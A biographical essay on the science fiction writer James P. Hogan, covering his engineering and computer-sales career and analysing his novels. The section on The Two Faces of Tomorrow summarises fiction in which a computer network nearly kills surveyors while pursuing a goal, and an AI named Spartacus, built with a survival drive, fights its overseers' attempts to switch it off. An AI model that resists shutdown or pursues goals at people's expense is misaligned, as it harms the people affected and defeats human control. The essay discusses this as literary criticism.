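# James P. Hogan (1941–2010): from engineering and computer sales to hard science fiction

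## Engineering training and computer sales, 1941–1977

James Patrick Hogan (27 June 1941 – 12 July 2010) was a British electronics engineer and computer salesman who became a science fiction novelist. He published his first book, *Inherit the Stars*, in 1977 and wrote full time from 1979 until his death. *James Hogan (1941-2010)* (2010), an obituary in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, calls him a hard SF writer. It lists three Seiun Awards, a Japanese prize that fans vote on, and two Prometheus Awards, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction about individual liberty.

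Hard science fiction, or hard SF, is science fiction whose plot depends on science or engineering that the author means to be accurate, or at least plausible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *hard science fiction* traces the phrase to the critic P. Schuyler Miller in the November 1957 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, and defines it as fiction that breaks no known scientific law, or that builds on the hard sciences. Writers have never kept strictly to known scientific law, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hard SF* notes that hard SF stories often contain time travel, faster-than-light ships and even telepathy. The entry describes a rigorous definition as probably impossible and emphasizes attitude instead. A hard SF story looks for natural explanations over supernatural ones, and almost always assumes that its problems have solutions.

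Hogan used both time machines and star drives, so he fits this looser account better than the dictionary's. He gave his own test in a 2001 interview with Michael Grossberg, a founder of the Libertarian Futurist Society, who published it in parts after Hogan's death. In *The Hogan interview, part 2*, Hogan says the science must be a necessary ingredient. If a writer could take it out and still have a story, he considered the result a romance or a Western in disguise.

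### Farnborough and the first engineering jobs

Hogan grew up around Portobello Road in west London and, according to Penguin Random House's *James P. Hogan*, attended the Cardinal Vaughan Grammar School in Kensington. He was born with badly deformed legs, and surgeons operated on him from the age of nine weeks until he was 14. He told Grossberg in *The Hogan interview, part 4* that he had "benefited immensely from science and progress", and he traced his faith in technology to that experience.

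Hogan left school at 16 and worked at odd jobs until he won a scholarship to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the British government's main centre for aircraft research, which also trained engineers. The five-year course covered the theory and practice of electrical, electronic and mechanical engineering. Spectrum Literary Agency's *James P. Hogan* says he emerged as "an electronics engineer specializing in digital systems". He later told Grossberg, in *Two-time Prometheus winner James Hogan*, that he taught himself computing. The two accounts are compatible, because digital electronics around 1960 meant designing circuits that switch between two states, and an engineer could do that well without having programmed a computer or learned what a chemist might use one for.

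Hogan then worked as a design engineer for several companies, a period he later described only in general terms. In "A Sure Bet" (1995), an interview with the society's newsletter, *Prometheus*, he said he had worked on control and instrumentation systems for science and industry. These electronic systems measure temperature, pressure or flow and adjust a heater or valve in response. The work was useful preparation for his later job selling computers.

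### From design to sales

During the 1960s Hogan moved from designing equipment to selling it. He worked for ITT, the American telecommunications group, and for Honeywell, an American maker of industrial controls that also built computers. In the 1970s he joined Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American company whose minicomputers, smaller and cheaper than other computers, were common in laboratories. He worked in its Laboratory Data Processing Group. For much of this time he was a sales engineer, a salesman with enough technical training to work out what system a customer needs. According to Locus, he rose to sales manager.

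Hogan's work took him around Europe. According to *James P. Hogan*, a 2003 profile in the online science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, he sold computer control and instrumentation systems for Honeywell and DEC, some of them the size of a room. In a 2004 interview quoted in Gizmodo's *R.I.P. hard science fiction writer James P. Hogan*, he recalled that by his mid-thirties he was travelling a lot, earning good money and meeting scientists in every discipline, and had no particular wish to change.

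### What a laboratory computer did

Hogan told Truesdale, in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* (1993), that he sold "real-time systems to scientists". A real-time system is a computer that reads and controls instruments or machinery as events happen. In most business computing of the period, clerks collected the week's payroll or invoices and the computer processed the whole batch afterwards. Archives of IT describes the career of one engineer who moved from commercial data processing to the automation division of Ferranti, a British electronics company, in 1963, where computers ran industrial plants.

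In a laboratory, such a machine could be attached to a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture such as petrol by blowing its vapour through a long, narrow tube. Different substances take different times to get through, and a detector at the far end produces a voltage that rises and falls as each one passes. Before computers, a pen drew this voltage on a moving strip of paper, and a chemist measured the peaks by hand, sometimes by cutting them out and weighing the paper. With a computer, the work took four steps (the figures are round numbers chosen for illustration).

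- *Sampling.* A clock triggers a reading ten times a second. A circuit called an analogue-to-digital converter turns each voltage into a whole number. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 possible values, so over a range of one volt it can tell apart steps of about a quarter of a thousandth of a volt.
- *Storage.* A run of 20 minutes yields 12,000 readings. A small machine of the early 1970s might have had room for 8,192 numbers in its main memory, and the program needed some of that. The computer therefore had to copy readings to tape or disk as it went, or boil them down while the run was still going on.
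- *Reduction.* The program finds where the voltage starts to climb and where it settles again, subtracts the background level, and adds up what is left. A peak 20 seconds wide contains 200 readings, and its area is the sum of those readings above background, each multiplied by a tenth of a second. If three substances give areas of 6, 3 and 1, they make up roughly 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the sample, once the chemist has corrected for the detector's greater sensitivity to some substances than to others.
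- *Display.* The curve appears on a screen and the percentages come out on a printer, minutes after the run and perhaps in time to adjust the next one.

The same computer could also raise the instrument's oven temperature on a schedule during the run, which is the control part of a real-time system.

Suppose the next customer is a physiologist who records electrical impulses from a nerve. An impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so ten readings a second would miss nearly all of them. Tracing its shape might take 20,000 readings a second, which would fill a memory of 8,192 numbers in four tenths of a second. The system therefore has to wait for the stimulus, record for a few thousandths of a second, and stop. If the response is fainter than the background noise, the physiologist can repeat the stimulus 100 times and have the computer average the results. Averaging preserves the response,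 which is the same each time, but reduces random noise by the square root of the number of repeats, here a factor of ten. An astronomer who counts single flashes of light through a whole night needs a pulse counter instead.

Before quoting for a computer, a salesman had to find out how fast the signal changed, how noisy it was, how long the experiment ran, and what number the scientist wanted from it. The answers determined which converter, clock, memory, storage and program the customer needed. If he guessed wrong, the customer was left with an expensive machine that could not run the experiment.

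### What Hogan said the work taught him

Hogan told Prometheus that to work out what system his customers needed, he had to try to understand the problems they were trying to solve, and that to get along with them, he had to write his proposals "in their language, not my language". His customers came from almost every field; at various times he named physicists, chemists, astronomers, biologists and nuclear engineers. Each knew one subject deeply, while Hogan, by dealing with all of them, got what he called a broad view of what they were doing and how it fitted together.

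Hogan also had to win over scientists who were suspicious of computers. He told Grossberg in *The Hogan interview, part 3* that computer jargon made them as nervous as their own jargon made outsiders, and that a salesman who could talk like a scientist was rare and put them at ease. He said he found it very easy to carry that language over into fiction. Like a computer salesman, a novelist who builds a plot on physics must explain a technical subject to people who have not studied it and may lose interest at any moment.

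He also learned from the job how research is done day to day. He complained to Grossberg that much science fiction caricatured scientists because its writers had never been inside a laboratory. His own knowledge came from "20 years as an electrical engineer and computer salesman". That figure is too high unless it includes his training. He turned 16 in June 1957 and the Farnborough course took five years, so he cannot have finished it before 1962, 14 years before he completed his first novel and 17 before he resigned from DEC.

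This account comes entirely from Hogan, in interviews he gave between 1993 and 2004, when he was an established author looking back on how he became one. No customer or colleague has left an account to check it against. His fiction offers some support. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P* severely criticises his prose and characters but praises *Inherit the Stars* for its exhilarating sense of "scientific minds at work on real problems", the skill he said he had picked up on the road. He told Prometheus that his fascination with science came first and drew him to that kind of job, and he never claimed that selling computers gave him the interest.

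### DEC, American firms and the move to Massachusetts

Hogan was fond of DEC and liked to contrast it with its larger rivals. He told Truesdale that IBM's people were easy to recognize by their blue suits and Honeywell's by the manuals under their arms, while DEC people came to work in Bermuda shorts, played guitars and stayed until three in the morning. Eight years later he described DEC to Grossberg in much the same way, with T-shirts instead of shorts. He admired how people at DEC could work with the dedication of someone running their own business while a big company protected them from the risks. He had worked for both DEC and Honeywell, but he knew IBM only as a competitor.

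His preference for American employers went back further. He told Grossberg that when he decided to move from electronics into computers, he applied to several British companies, found their technical people brilliant but their marketing poor, and resolved never to work for a British company again. He gave no date, but Honeywell seems to have been his first computer employer, which would put the applications in the 1960s. His employment record fits the resolution, since ITT, Honeywell and DEC were all American. He faulted the British companies' marketing, not their technical ability. Ferranti had a prototype control system running at a chemical works in Fleetwood, in the north of England, by about 1963, so British firms could certainly build the kind of machine Hogan went on to sell.

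By his own account, DEC first sent Hogan to the United States in the early 1970s. America struck him as a wonderland of people who had walked on the moon and were building 747s. He liked its individualism and can-do attitude, which he contrasted with an English upbringing that he thought taught children to keep to their class and to regard technology as bad.

In 1977 DEC transferred Hogan to Massachusetts to run its sales training. Penguin Random House gives his title as Senior Sales Training Consultant, with a focus on minicomputers in science and research, and dates the move to the middle of the year. Grossberg dates it to 1979 in an interview question, but Hogan gives 1977 elsewhere in the same interview, as does the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Hogan told Grossberg that the company moved him, but he told Truesdale that he left because of the Callaghan government, the Labour administration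 that took office in 1976, and because socialism had driven the bright people out of England. Probably DEC offered him the transfer and his opinion of Britain made it easy to accept.

Accounts also differ on where he worked. Some say Boston, but the Spectrum Literary Agency says Marlborough, where it places DEC's scientific computing group. The interview with Grossberg also mentions Maynard, the site of DEC's headquarters, but as the workplace of Hogan's colleague Ashley Grayson. Marlborough is the best supported, because the agency places Hogan's own group there, and "Boston" is probably shorthand, since the town is within commuting distance of the city. Hogan was already a published author when he started there. That May, Ballantine Books had published *Inherit the Stars*, which he wrote to win an office bet.

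## The first novel and the move to full-time writing, 1974–1979

According to Steve Holland (2010), in the Guardian's *James P Hogan obituary*, Hogan decided at 16 to become a writer, but somebody asked what he had to say, after only 16 years, that the world was waiting to read. Hogan thought this a good point and dropped the idea. He returned to it in the mid-1970s because of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film directed by Stanley Kubrick, who wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, scientists dig up a black slab that has been buried on the Moon for millions of years. The trail leads an astronaut to Jupiter, where he falls through coloured light, grows old in a bedroom and becomes a glowing foetus in space.

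Hogan loved the spaceships and the mystery on the Moon in *2001: A Space Odyssey* but could not understand the ending, which he described to Strange Horizons as "babies in bubbles and old men dropping teacups". He was still complaining at the office the next day when a colleague told him to write something that made more sense, and he said he would. Someone else said he would never get it published, and the office bet on it. He bought a typewriter and worked in the evenings.

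He told Prometheus that the book took a couple of years. He had a finished manuscript in 1976, so the bet probably dates from about 1974, the year he joined DEC and six years after the film came out. In the 2004 interview that Gizmodo quotes, he said of his opening that he "stole Arthur's plot idea shamelessly".

### The bet and the manuscript

Hogan told this story for years, and the details changed. In 1993 he told Truesdale only that everyone had put money on it. In the 2003 profile, one colleague bets him £5, yet he collects £50. SFScope's *Author James P. Hogan Dies* (2010) describes a single £50 bet. Grossberg, in *What two-time Prometheus winner wrote his first novel*, quotes a version in which "We all bet five (British) pounds on it," which would reconcile the sums if ten colleagues each bet £5.

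When Hogan finished the book, he had no idea what to do with it. He asked around DEC for the company's science fiction expert, and people kept naming Ashley Grayson, a software support specialist in Massachusetts who went to conventions and knew editors. Hogan met Grayson on Cape Cod in 1976, left the manuscript with him, flew home and largely forgot about it.

He told Truesdale, Prometheus and Strange Horizons that the occasion was a DEC sales meeting. In the 2001 interview with Grossberg, he said it was a science fiction convention, which he had registered for so that he could go with Grayson. The sales meeting is more likely, because it appears in the two earliest versions and again in 2003, and it gave a salesman based in England a reason to cross the Atlantic. Grayson was the one who went to conventions, and Hogan may have confused the two events.

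About six weeks later, Judy-Lynn del Rey, an editor at Ballantine Books in New York, wrote to offer him a contract. Hogan said he had never heard of her or of Ballantine. He is the only source for this account, though an offer in 1976 is consistent with the paperback's publication in May 1977.

Hogan eventually put his complaint to Clarke in person, and he left two versions of the reply. In 1995 he told Prometheus that he asked Clarke over dinner in Boston what the ending of *2001* meant, and that Clarke answered, "I haven't the faintest idea." According to Hogan, Clarke added that the film-makers had quarrelled over the ending and he had walked away. Hogan repeated this account on his website, in a passage that *Review of Inherit the Stars* (2022) quotes, and added that del Rey was at the table. But in Hogan's introduction to *The Two Moons*, a 2006 volume containing his first two Giants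 novels, Clarke tells him that *Inherit the Stars* had an ending that made more sense than that of *2001*, though the ending of *2001* made more money.

Clarke may have said both. He was probably joking in the first case, since his own novel of *2001*, published in 1968, plainly explains that at the end aliens turn the astronaut into a higher form of life. Hogan's accounts of the date also differ. He told Prometheus that the dinner took place "many years later", but on his website he says he was living in Massachusetts at the time, which puts it within about three years of the publication of his first novel.

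### A dead man on the Moon

In 2027, at the start of *Inherit the Stars*, a survey crew on the Moon finds a body in a spacesuit. The investigators call him Charlie. He is human in every detail and has been dead for 50,000 years. Reviewers and obituarists have misreported this premise. Holland describes "an oversized humanoid skeleton", which confuses Charlie with the eight-foot aliens who appear later, and Classics of Science Fiction's *Inherit the Stars by James P. Hogan* (2025) halves his age. The fullest account, Adrian Simmons's Black Gate review *A Calm Book for a Mad Time*, describes Charlie as an ordinary man, 50,000 years old.

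The characters first consider two explanations for Charlie's origin. The biologist Christian Danchekker argues that Charlie must come from Earth, because evolution depends on so many accidents that it would never produce the same species twice. Earth must therefore have had an earlier civilization. But people who could reach the Moon would have left mines, cities and rubbish, and nobody has found such remains. The other explanation, that Charlie came from another world, accounts for the missing ruins but does not answer Danchekker's objection.

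The physicist Victor Hunt leads the attempt to settle the matter, and the first real evidence comes from Charlie's belongings. The scientists struggle with a table of symbols until Lyn Garland, an assistant, glances at it and sees that it is a calendar. Charlie's people, whom the investigators call Lunarians, had a year of 1,700 days. Their records show a cold planet with huge ice caps and unfamiliar continents. Charlie was also carrying a tin of fish unrelated to anything that ever lived on Earth.

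A reader can estimate such a planet's distance from the Sun using Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's year, in Earth years, equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance. If the Lunarian day was about as long as ours, 1,700 days is 4.65 years. The square of that is 21.7, and the cube root of 21.7 is 2.8. The asteroid belt lies at about 2.8 times Earth's distance, and in the novel an expedition finds that the asteroids are pieces of a planet about the size of Earth, which the investigators name Minerva. This rules out the lost civilization on Earth, but it makes Danchekker's objection harder to answer, because humans now seem to have evolved on two planets.

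Explorers find the answer in a wrecked alien ship under the ice of Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter. The ship is 25 million years old in the novel, though Simmons gives five million. Its crew were the eight-foot giants, and their anatomy shows that they were distant relations of Charlie's fish, so the giants were Minerva's real natives. The ship also carried animals from Earth, including primates. Charlie's ancestors were therefore Earth animals, as Danchekker thought, but he was wrong about where they became human. The giants had taken them to Minerva, where they evolved into humans after the giants had gone.

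Charlie's journal still presents a contradiction. He was a soldier in a war between Minerva's two great powers, and he describes standing on the Moon and watching the planet's destruction. But Minerva would never have been more than a point of light from our Moon, and the Lunarians had no reliable means of travelling between planets. If they had managed to bring an arsenal as far as our Moon, it is hard to see why they never went on to Earth, which was close by, warm and habitable, to escape their ice age. Another clue is that debris bombarded the far side of the Moon at about the time Charlie died.

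Hunt finds that the journal was accurate and that everyone had made the same unstated mistake of assuming the Moon had always orbited Earth, when it had originally orbited Minerva. Charlie died there within sight of his home planet. Rubble from Minerva hit the side of the moon that faced it, and the moon then drifted towards the Sun until Earth captured it. Danchekker adds that a few survivors reached Earth, lost their civilization, exterminated the Neanderthals and became the ancestors of everyone now alive.

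### How hard is the answer?

The reasoning in *Inherit the Stars* is careful, but the novel's theory of the Moon and of human descent is false, and much of the evidence against it already existed in 1977.

If human ancestors had left Earth 25 million years ago and chimpanzee ancestors had stayed, humans and chimpanzees would be very distantly related. In 1967 the biochemists Vincent Sarich and Allan Wilson compared blood proteins and estimated that the two lines parted only about five million years ago. Later DNA studies have changed that estimate by no more than a few million years. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* in Africa go back about 300,000 years, long before Charlie. In May 2010, two months before Hogan died, geneticists published a draft of the Neanderthal genome and showed that people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. The two groups had children together, which would be impossible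 for lineages that had been separate for 25 million years.

The wandering Moon was a more respectable idea. Capture was one of several theories of the Moon's origin that astronomers still discussed in the 1970s, but they placed it billions of years ago, with good reason. In 1963 the palaeontologist John Wells counted the daily growth lines in fossil corals almost 400 million years old and found about 400 per year, which meant that Earth was spinning faster then. It has slowed mainly because the Moon raises tides, so the Moon must have been in place throughout that time. Rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back also have the same proportions of oxygen isotopes as rocks on Earth, while most meteorites from the asteroid belt do not. Most planetary scientists now believe that a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth some 4.5 billion years ago, and that the Moon formed from the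 debris.

Hogan turns Minerva's outer layers into the asteroids and its core into Pluto, but together these account for less than 1 per cent of the planet's mass. All the asteroids combined have about 3 per cent of the Moon's mass. Pluto has about 0.2 per cent of Earth's mass, which astronomers could measure accurately after discovering its moon Charon in 1978, a year after the book came out.

The far side of the Moon has more craters than the near side, and *Review of Inherit the Stars* suggests that this observation gave Hogan the idea. The usual explanation is that lava flooded much of the near side more than three billion years ago and buried the craters there. The reviewer accepts that later discoveries have overturned important parts of Hogan's thesis, but still ranks the book among the best hard SF. Simmons is warier and compares the plot to the work of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed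 that near-collisions between planets shaped ancient history, a theory scientists reject. He also finds it hard to tell where Hogan departs from the real research of the 1970s.

The novel only partly meets the strict dictionary definition of hard SF, but it is about as hard as the genre gets by the looser test of attitude, since everything in it has a natural cause that patient people can find.

### Scientists without a villain

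Readers liked the book in large part for this patience. Vintage Pop Fictions' *James P. Hogan's Inherit the Stars* (2019) compares how the characters weigh and fit together evidence to how detectives work in golden-age mysteries, the puzzle stories of the 1920s and 1930s. The reader gets the calendar, the fish and the journal along with the scientists and can try to solve the mystery before they do. The reviewer at Classics of Science Fiction had read the book in 1992, and it kept him guessing again when he reread it. He took this as a mixed compliment, because it meant he had forgotten the story, and he describes the novel as scientists talking about one mystery after another with no real plot.

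The novel has no villain. Hogan told Grossberg that a story needs tension, but that films always make the problem physical and the solution violent, while the things he found most exciting involved no violence. His characters fight "an intellectual battle against ignorance". Simmons calls the story dull, with no real tension or action, but when he read it in the autumn of 2020, he found a book full of calm, reasonable people a relief. He says its enemy, if it has one, is orthodoxy, and Danchekker usually speaks for it. Simmons also points out that Danchekker's objections about evolution are correct. This helps the book a good deal, because Hunt cannot win simply by being bolder than a stuffy, mistaken colleague.

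Hunt moves through geology, biology and chemistry as easily as through physics, often more easily than the specialists do. He closely resembles the salesman Hogan said he had been, who talked to every laboratory and saw how the pieces fit. Hogan's engineering background also shows in less successful passages. One follows a single signal from Ganymede to mission control in Texas through every computer, relay and satellite on the route, and Simmons counts at least half a dozen like it.

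Hogan said he received fan letters from Isaac Asimov, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Bevan French, who worked on NASA's lunar programme. He also told Grossberg that del Rey made sure such people knew about her writers' books, so the letters were not entirely spontaneous. Hogan is the only source for Sagan's letter, but Asimov's praise has some support outside Hogan's interviews. The publisher's text for *The Two Moons* on Apple Books quotes Asimov as writing "Pure science fiction ... Arthur Clarke, move over!"

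The book's printings suggest that it sold steadily. Author Wars' bibliographic listing for *Inherit the Stars* dates the second printing to March 1978, ten months after the first, and another Author Wars entry dates the fourth to November 1979. Stephen R. Donaldson won the 1979 John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, although SFScope says that Hogan did.

### What Judy-Lynn del Rey taught him

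Hogan considered himself lucky to have had del Rey as his first editor. When she telephoned about a manuscript and he began to hedge, she told him, "Hogan, if I was crazy about it I wouldn't have called." He told Truesdale that her letters about his first book or two were superb lessons in how to structure a novel, and that she needed to write fewer of them as he learned. She did not argue with his opinions, but she told him to cut if he went on about them for fifty pages and nobody cared.

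Hogan remembered her definition of a novel as a story about "people we care about, who try to solve problems that matter". He liked it because it ruled out so much. A writer who proposes a book about Earth collapsing under communism has an idea but still needs a story. *Inherit the Stars* meets half of the definition. Few problems matter more than where humanity came from, but even the book's admirers seldom claim to care much about Hunt.

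### Three conditions for resigning

After DEC transferred him to Massachusetts in 1977, Hogan was close enough to New York to get to know del Rey and her husband Lester, also a writer and editor, socially. They and others in the business gave him the same warning, he told Grossberg: a new writer's worst mistake is to publish one book, give up his job and "buy a cigarette holder and a floppy hat". As a general rule, he said, income falls by half when a writer resigns. So he set three conditions:

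- He must have five books behind him.
- Sales of each new book must peak higher than those of the last, as a sign that a growing number of readers were waiting for the next one.
- He must have enough cash in the bank to live on for a year.

He gave different versions of the first condition. In 2001 he told Grossberg that the five books had to be published. According to the 2003 profile, they only had to be sold, and by late 1979 he had written five and published three. Telltale Books' bibliography fits neither account exactly. It lists four novels published by the end of 1979: *Inherit the Stars* (May 1977), *The Genesis Machine* (April 1978), *The Gentle Giants of Ganymede* (mid-1978) and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (June 1979). The fifth, *Thrice Upon a Time*, came out in March 1980.

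Penguin Random House says that Hogan began writing full time at the end of 1979. SFScope also says he left his job late that year, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 1979 too. By then he had published four books, and Ballantine must already have bought the fifth, which came out within about three months. These dates fit the version in which he resigned after selling five books. If he had waited until five were published, he could not have resigned before March 1980, and one article by Grossberg does give 1980.

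The other two conditions are harder to check. The fourth printing of *Inherit the Stars* appeared in November 1979, just before he left, so people were still buying his first novel after three more had come out. This is consistent with a growing readership but does not show that each book outsold the one before, and only Hogan knew how much money he had in the bank. His colleagues at DEC had meanwhile made and lost a second bet, this time on whether he would become a full-time writer.

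## The main novels and the books on artificial intelligence, 1978–1998

Hogan wrote four more novels before he left DEC. One continued the story of the Ganymede giants. Each of the others took a device that science fiction usually takes for granted and built the plot on how people would acquire it and what it would do to them. Hogan made light of these choices in Baen Books' *Getting Here from There*, an autobiographical essay from about 1988. "Every S.F. writer has to do an intelligent computer book," he wrote, and he said the same of time travel. The essay also changes two parts of the story of his early career. Hogan says that he left Farnborough before the course ended and qualified through part-time study, and that London publishers and agents had already turned down *Inherit the Stars* when he took it to Cape Cod.

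### A star drive and a bomb

Some of the physicists Hogan sold computers to had given up science fiction because they found its science too simple. He wrote *The Genesis Machine* (1978) for readers like them. He told Grossberg that most writers use a faster-than-light drive only to move characters about, and that he saw a story in how somebody would discover one. The novel's conflict comes from governments' tendency to turn new physics into weapons. A star drive would be an obvious candidate: "If you can send the spaceship, you can send the bomb."

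The American government has drafted the hero, physicist Bradley Clifford, into military research. He works out a theory that promises control over gravity, but he finds the establishment stifling and leaves to develop the theory with a small team. Officials notice the theory's military value and bring the team back under state control, and Clifford reluctantly agrees to build them a superweapon. The machine he delivers can release devastating energy, but he has designed it to prevent anyone from ever using such weapons. The same physics also opens the way to interstellar travel.

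This is a persuasive account of how a discovery might grow out of research aimed at something else. The politics are weaker. The ending takes an overwhelming weapon away from governments and leaves it under the control of Clifford and his friends, and it is happy only because Clifford happens to be decent.

### *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*: the accident

Hogan's "intelligent computer book" appeared in 1979 and is set in the mid-21st century, when computer networks run much of the world's affairs. Engineers have recently given one network, TITAN, a set of self-teaching programs called HESPER so it can make connections for itself. A survey crew on the Moon needs to reshape the landscape for a construction project and asks the system what resources are available. HESPER finds that a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult that throws lunar rock into space, could drop its loads on the ridge they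 want cleared, and directs them there. The bombardment clears the ground as requested but nearly kills the surveyors.

The crew wanted the ridge removed, and the network found a quick way to do it. Nothing had malfunctioned. A human engineer would have known not to use that method while people were standing nearby. HESPER lacked this background knowledge, and nobody had thought to add it because people so rarely need to say it. Adding this one rule afterwards would not help much, since the next accident would come from some other piece of common knowledge that HESPER lacked.

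Raymond Dyer, the computer scientist at the centre of the novel, has been working on this problem. His university laboratory puts programs into a simulated everyday world to see whether they can learn common sense as a child does. According to a plot summary on the American political website Daily Kos, he has assured a visiting reporter, Laura Fenning, that no serious obstacles lie ahead. Then officials in Washington call him in to explain the accident. Removing HESPER would be safe for the moment, but the networks already have more work than they can handle, and the work is getting harder. Keeping HESPER, or replacing it with something cleverer, risks a worse surprise on an irreplaceable planet.

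### Provoking Spartacus

Dyer remembers that biologists once moved dangerous research to a space station so that a leak could not reach Earth, and he proposes doing the same with a computer. The government takes over a nearly finished orbital city with its own factories and names it Janus, after the two-faced Roman god, because the experiment will show which of two futures is possible. Either people can use artificial intelligence safely, or they must develop it no further. The program that will run Janus is named Spartacus, after the gladiator who led a slave revolt against Rome.

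The experiment goes roughly as follows:

- The team gives Spartacus everything that a future system on Earth might have, including repair drones, access to all its own hardware, and factories that can make new parts.
- Dyer's group programs it with "instincts", among them a drive to survive.
- Soldiers, scientists and volunteers move in, and Spartacus runs the station for them.
- The team then interferes with its work, a little more each time, to find out whether it will turn hostile and whether they can still switch it off if it does.

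Life on Janus is pleasant at first, which strengthens the case for having such a system, but the interference changes that. If somebody cuts a power line, a program whose job is to keep power flowing sends a drone to mend it. If the line fails again, the program may lay a second one, and if both fail, it has reason to look for a cause and guard against it, all without malice. In the novel, Spartacus begins with no idea of what a human being is. It gradually infers that something outside itself keeps causing the trouble, and acts to stop it. The humans respond with stronger measures, Spartacus counters those, and people start to die.

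Daily Kos compares the story with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and asks how a robot would know what a human being is. An order never to harm people would have protected nobody on Janus, because Spartacus could not tell a person from any other obstruction.

### What the test assumes, and how it ends

Hogan makes good use of a flaw in the plan. The planners can learn something about Earth from the test only if Spartacus has the powers that a real network would have, but those powers, above all the ability to repair and extend itself, make it hard to stop. The planners also assume that distance will contain it. In the publisher's summary of Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), a posthumous volume that reprints the novel, the last resort is to destroy the station, "unless" Spartacus carries the fight to Earth first.

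SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999), a short review, describes the premise as a chain of likelihoods: an intelligent machine will probably be self-aware, a self-aware machine will probably want to survive, and a machine that wants to survive may want to remove threats, such as people. The experiment cannot test the second step. The team "programmed" Spartacus with a survival instinct, according to the publisher's description on FictionDB's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, so its behaviour cannot show whether a machine without the instinct would develop one. Dyer's side has a reasonable defence, which is that if people can shut down a machine built to resist them, they can presumably shut down a milder one. But this reasoning works only if they succeed. If they fail, they will have learned that a machine designed to fight back can win, but little about the network at home.

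They do fail, and nobody regains control by force. The war ends when Spartacus realizes that the shapes it has been fighting are also intelligent beings with the same drive to survive, and stops attacking them. Daily Kos calls this a happy ending that makes sense within the story, and adds that the novel presents such an outcome as nearly impossible.

The ending shows that a machine might come to respect people by understanding them, but it gives no reason to expect this. Knowing that another creature wants to live doesn't entail respecting it, since a general may know this about the enemy and still attack. Spartacus also reaches its conclusion after people have died, and the characters run the experiment once. Janus fails as a demonstration of control despite its lucky outcome, and a cautious government would have taken the results as a reason to freeze the technology.

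SFBook's reviewer complains that the fight takes over so early that the original question is lost. That is fair to the second half, where the practical problem is how to survive the next attack. The reviewer also tires of characters who are amazed whenever the machine draws a simple conclusion, but finds them deeper than Hogan's usual characters. The opening holds up best, because the accident on the Moon takes only a few pages and doesn't depend on self-awareness, instinct or war.

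### A lamp and thirty seconds

In *Thrice Upon a Time* (1980), only messages travel through time. Hogan told *Strange Horizons* that it was one of his favourites among his own books, and that he had reduced the problem of changing the past to a lamp, a button and a signal that goes back 30 seconds.

Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 30 seconds earlier. At noon an experimenter sees the lamp come on, so he expects to press the button 30 seconds later. Out of curiosity, he decides not to. If he keeps to his decision, the lamp will have come on without anyone pressing the button.

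Hogan avoids the paradox by supposing that there is one history and that a signal sent into the past rewrites it. Suppose the lamp is dark at noon and the experimenter presses the button 30 seconds later. The signal arrives at noon and lights the lamp, and everything after noon happens afresh, replacing the half-minute from which the signal was sent. In the new version he need not press the button. The paradox could also be avoided if history were fixed, so that something always made him press the button, or if the signal came from a different universe, where he did press it.

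Under this solution, anyone who sends a message erases his own recent past. Nobody would miss 30 seconds, but the novel's characters soon need to send warnings over much longer stretches. Murdoch Ross and his friend Lee Walker find that Murdoch's grandfather, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, has built such a machine in his Scottish castle. A new fusion plant has released microscopic black holes that threaten the planet. Sending a warning erases months of everybody's life, and it affects both a romance of Murdoch's and the course of Lee's deadly illness. The warnings avert the catastrophe, but they leave the reader worrying about the people the new history has replaced, who cannot remember what they lost.

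### Children without parents

The idea for *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982) came from a conversation in an English pub. Somebody asked Hogan how to solve the conflict in Northern Ireland, and he said there was no solution unless you could "separate the children from the adults for one generation". He says in the Baen Books essay that he began thinking about the book at least six years before it came out, which puts the conversation in about 1976. Machines would have to raise the separated children, and Hogan asked why this upbringing should not be warm and even charming, rather than cold and sinister as most people imagined it. He pointed out that children love machines and that schools have trouble getting them out of the computer room. He first tried the idea in a short story, "Silver Shoes for a Princess".

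In the novel, scientists who expect a world war launch a probe to Alpha Centauri with human genetic data stored in its computers. On a planet named Chiron, robots turn the data into embryos, raise the children and build them homes. The Chironians grow up with fusion power, unlimited robot labour and no inherited quarrels. They have no money or government, and people earn standing by being good at something. An American starship, the *Mayflower II*, then arrives to claim the planet for an authoritarian Earth.

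The invasion fails because the Chironians do not behave like subjects. They are friendly to the soldiers and settlers, ignore orders, and let the newcomers take what they need. One by one, nearly everybody on the ship sees that they could live like this too, and deserts. The remaining hard core stage a coup and threaten the planet from the ship's detachable battle module, which the Chironians destroy with an antimatter beam.

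Hogan's remark in the pub was about prejudice, which parents hand down, but his thought experiment also removes scarcity. The Chironians have never been short of anything, and people with nothing to compete for might get along reasonably well whoever had raised them. The two causes can't be separated in the novel, and a solution that required both would not have helped Northern Ireland.

In the mid-1980s a Polish science fiction magazine, *Fantastyka*, serialized the book. The publishers had no way to send Hogan's fee abroad, so they put it into a local bank account. By the time he went to collect it, inflation had reduced its value to $8.43. He liked to joke that the United States had spent trillions on bombers and submarines to no effect, whereas "my tab for toppling the Soviet Empire" was $8.43. He did believe, though, that readers in the Eastern bloc had enjoyed the novel's recipe for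 bringing down a regime that has all the guns. Polish readers had little need of this lesson, since the trade union Solidarity had been organizing mass strikes there from 1980, two years before the book appeared.

### *The Proteus Operation* and many worlds

Hogan returned to the theme of changing the past in *The Proteus Operation* (1985). Germany has won the Second World War with the help of time travellers from the 21st century, and in the Nazi-dominated world of 1975 an Anglo-American team goes back to prevent the German victory. Churchill, Einstein and a young Isaac Asimov appear as characters. Hogan told Truesdale that after writing the prologue he read about the period for a year and a half before starting chapter one, and used perhaps 5 per cent of what he learned. The team succeeds, producing the history we know.

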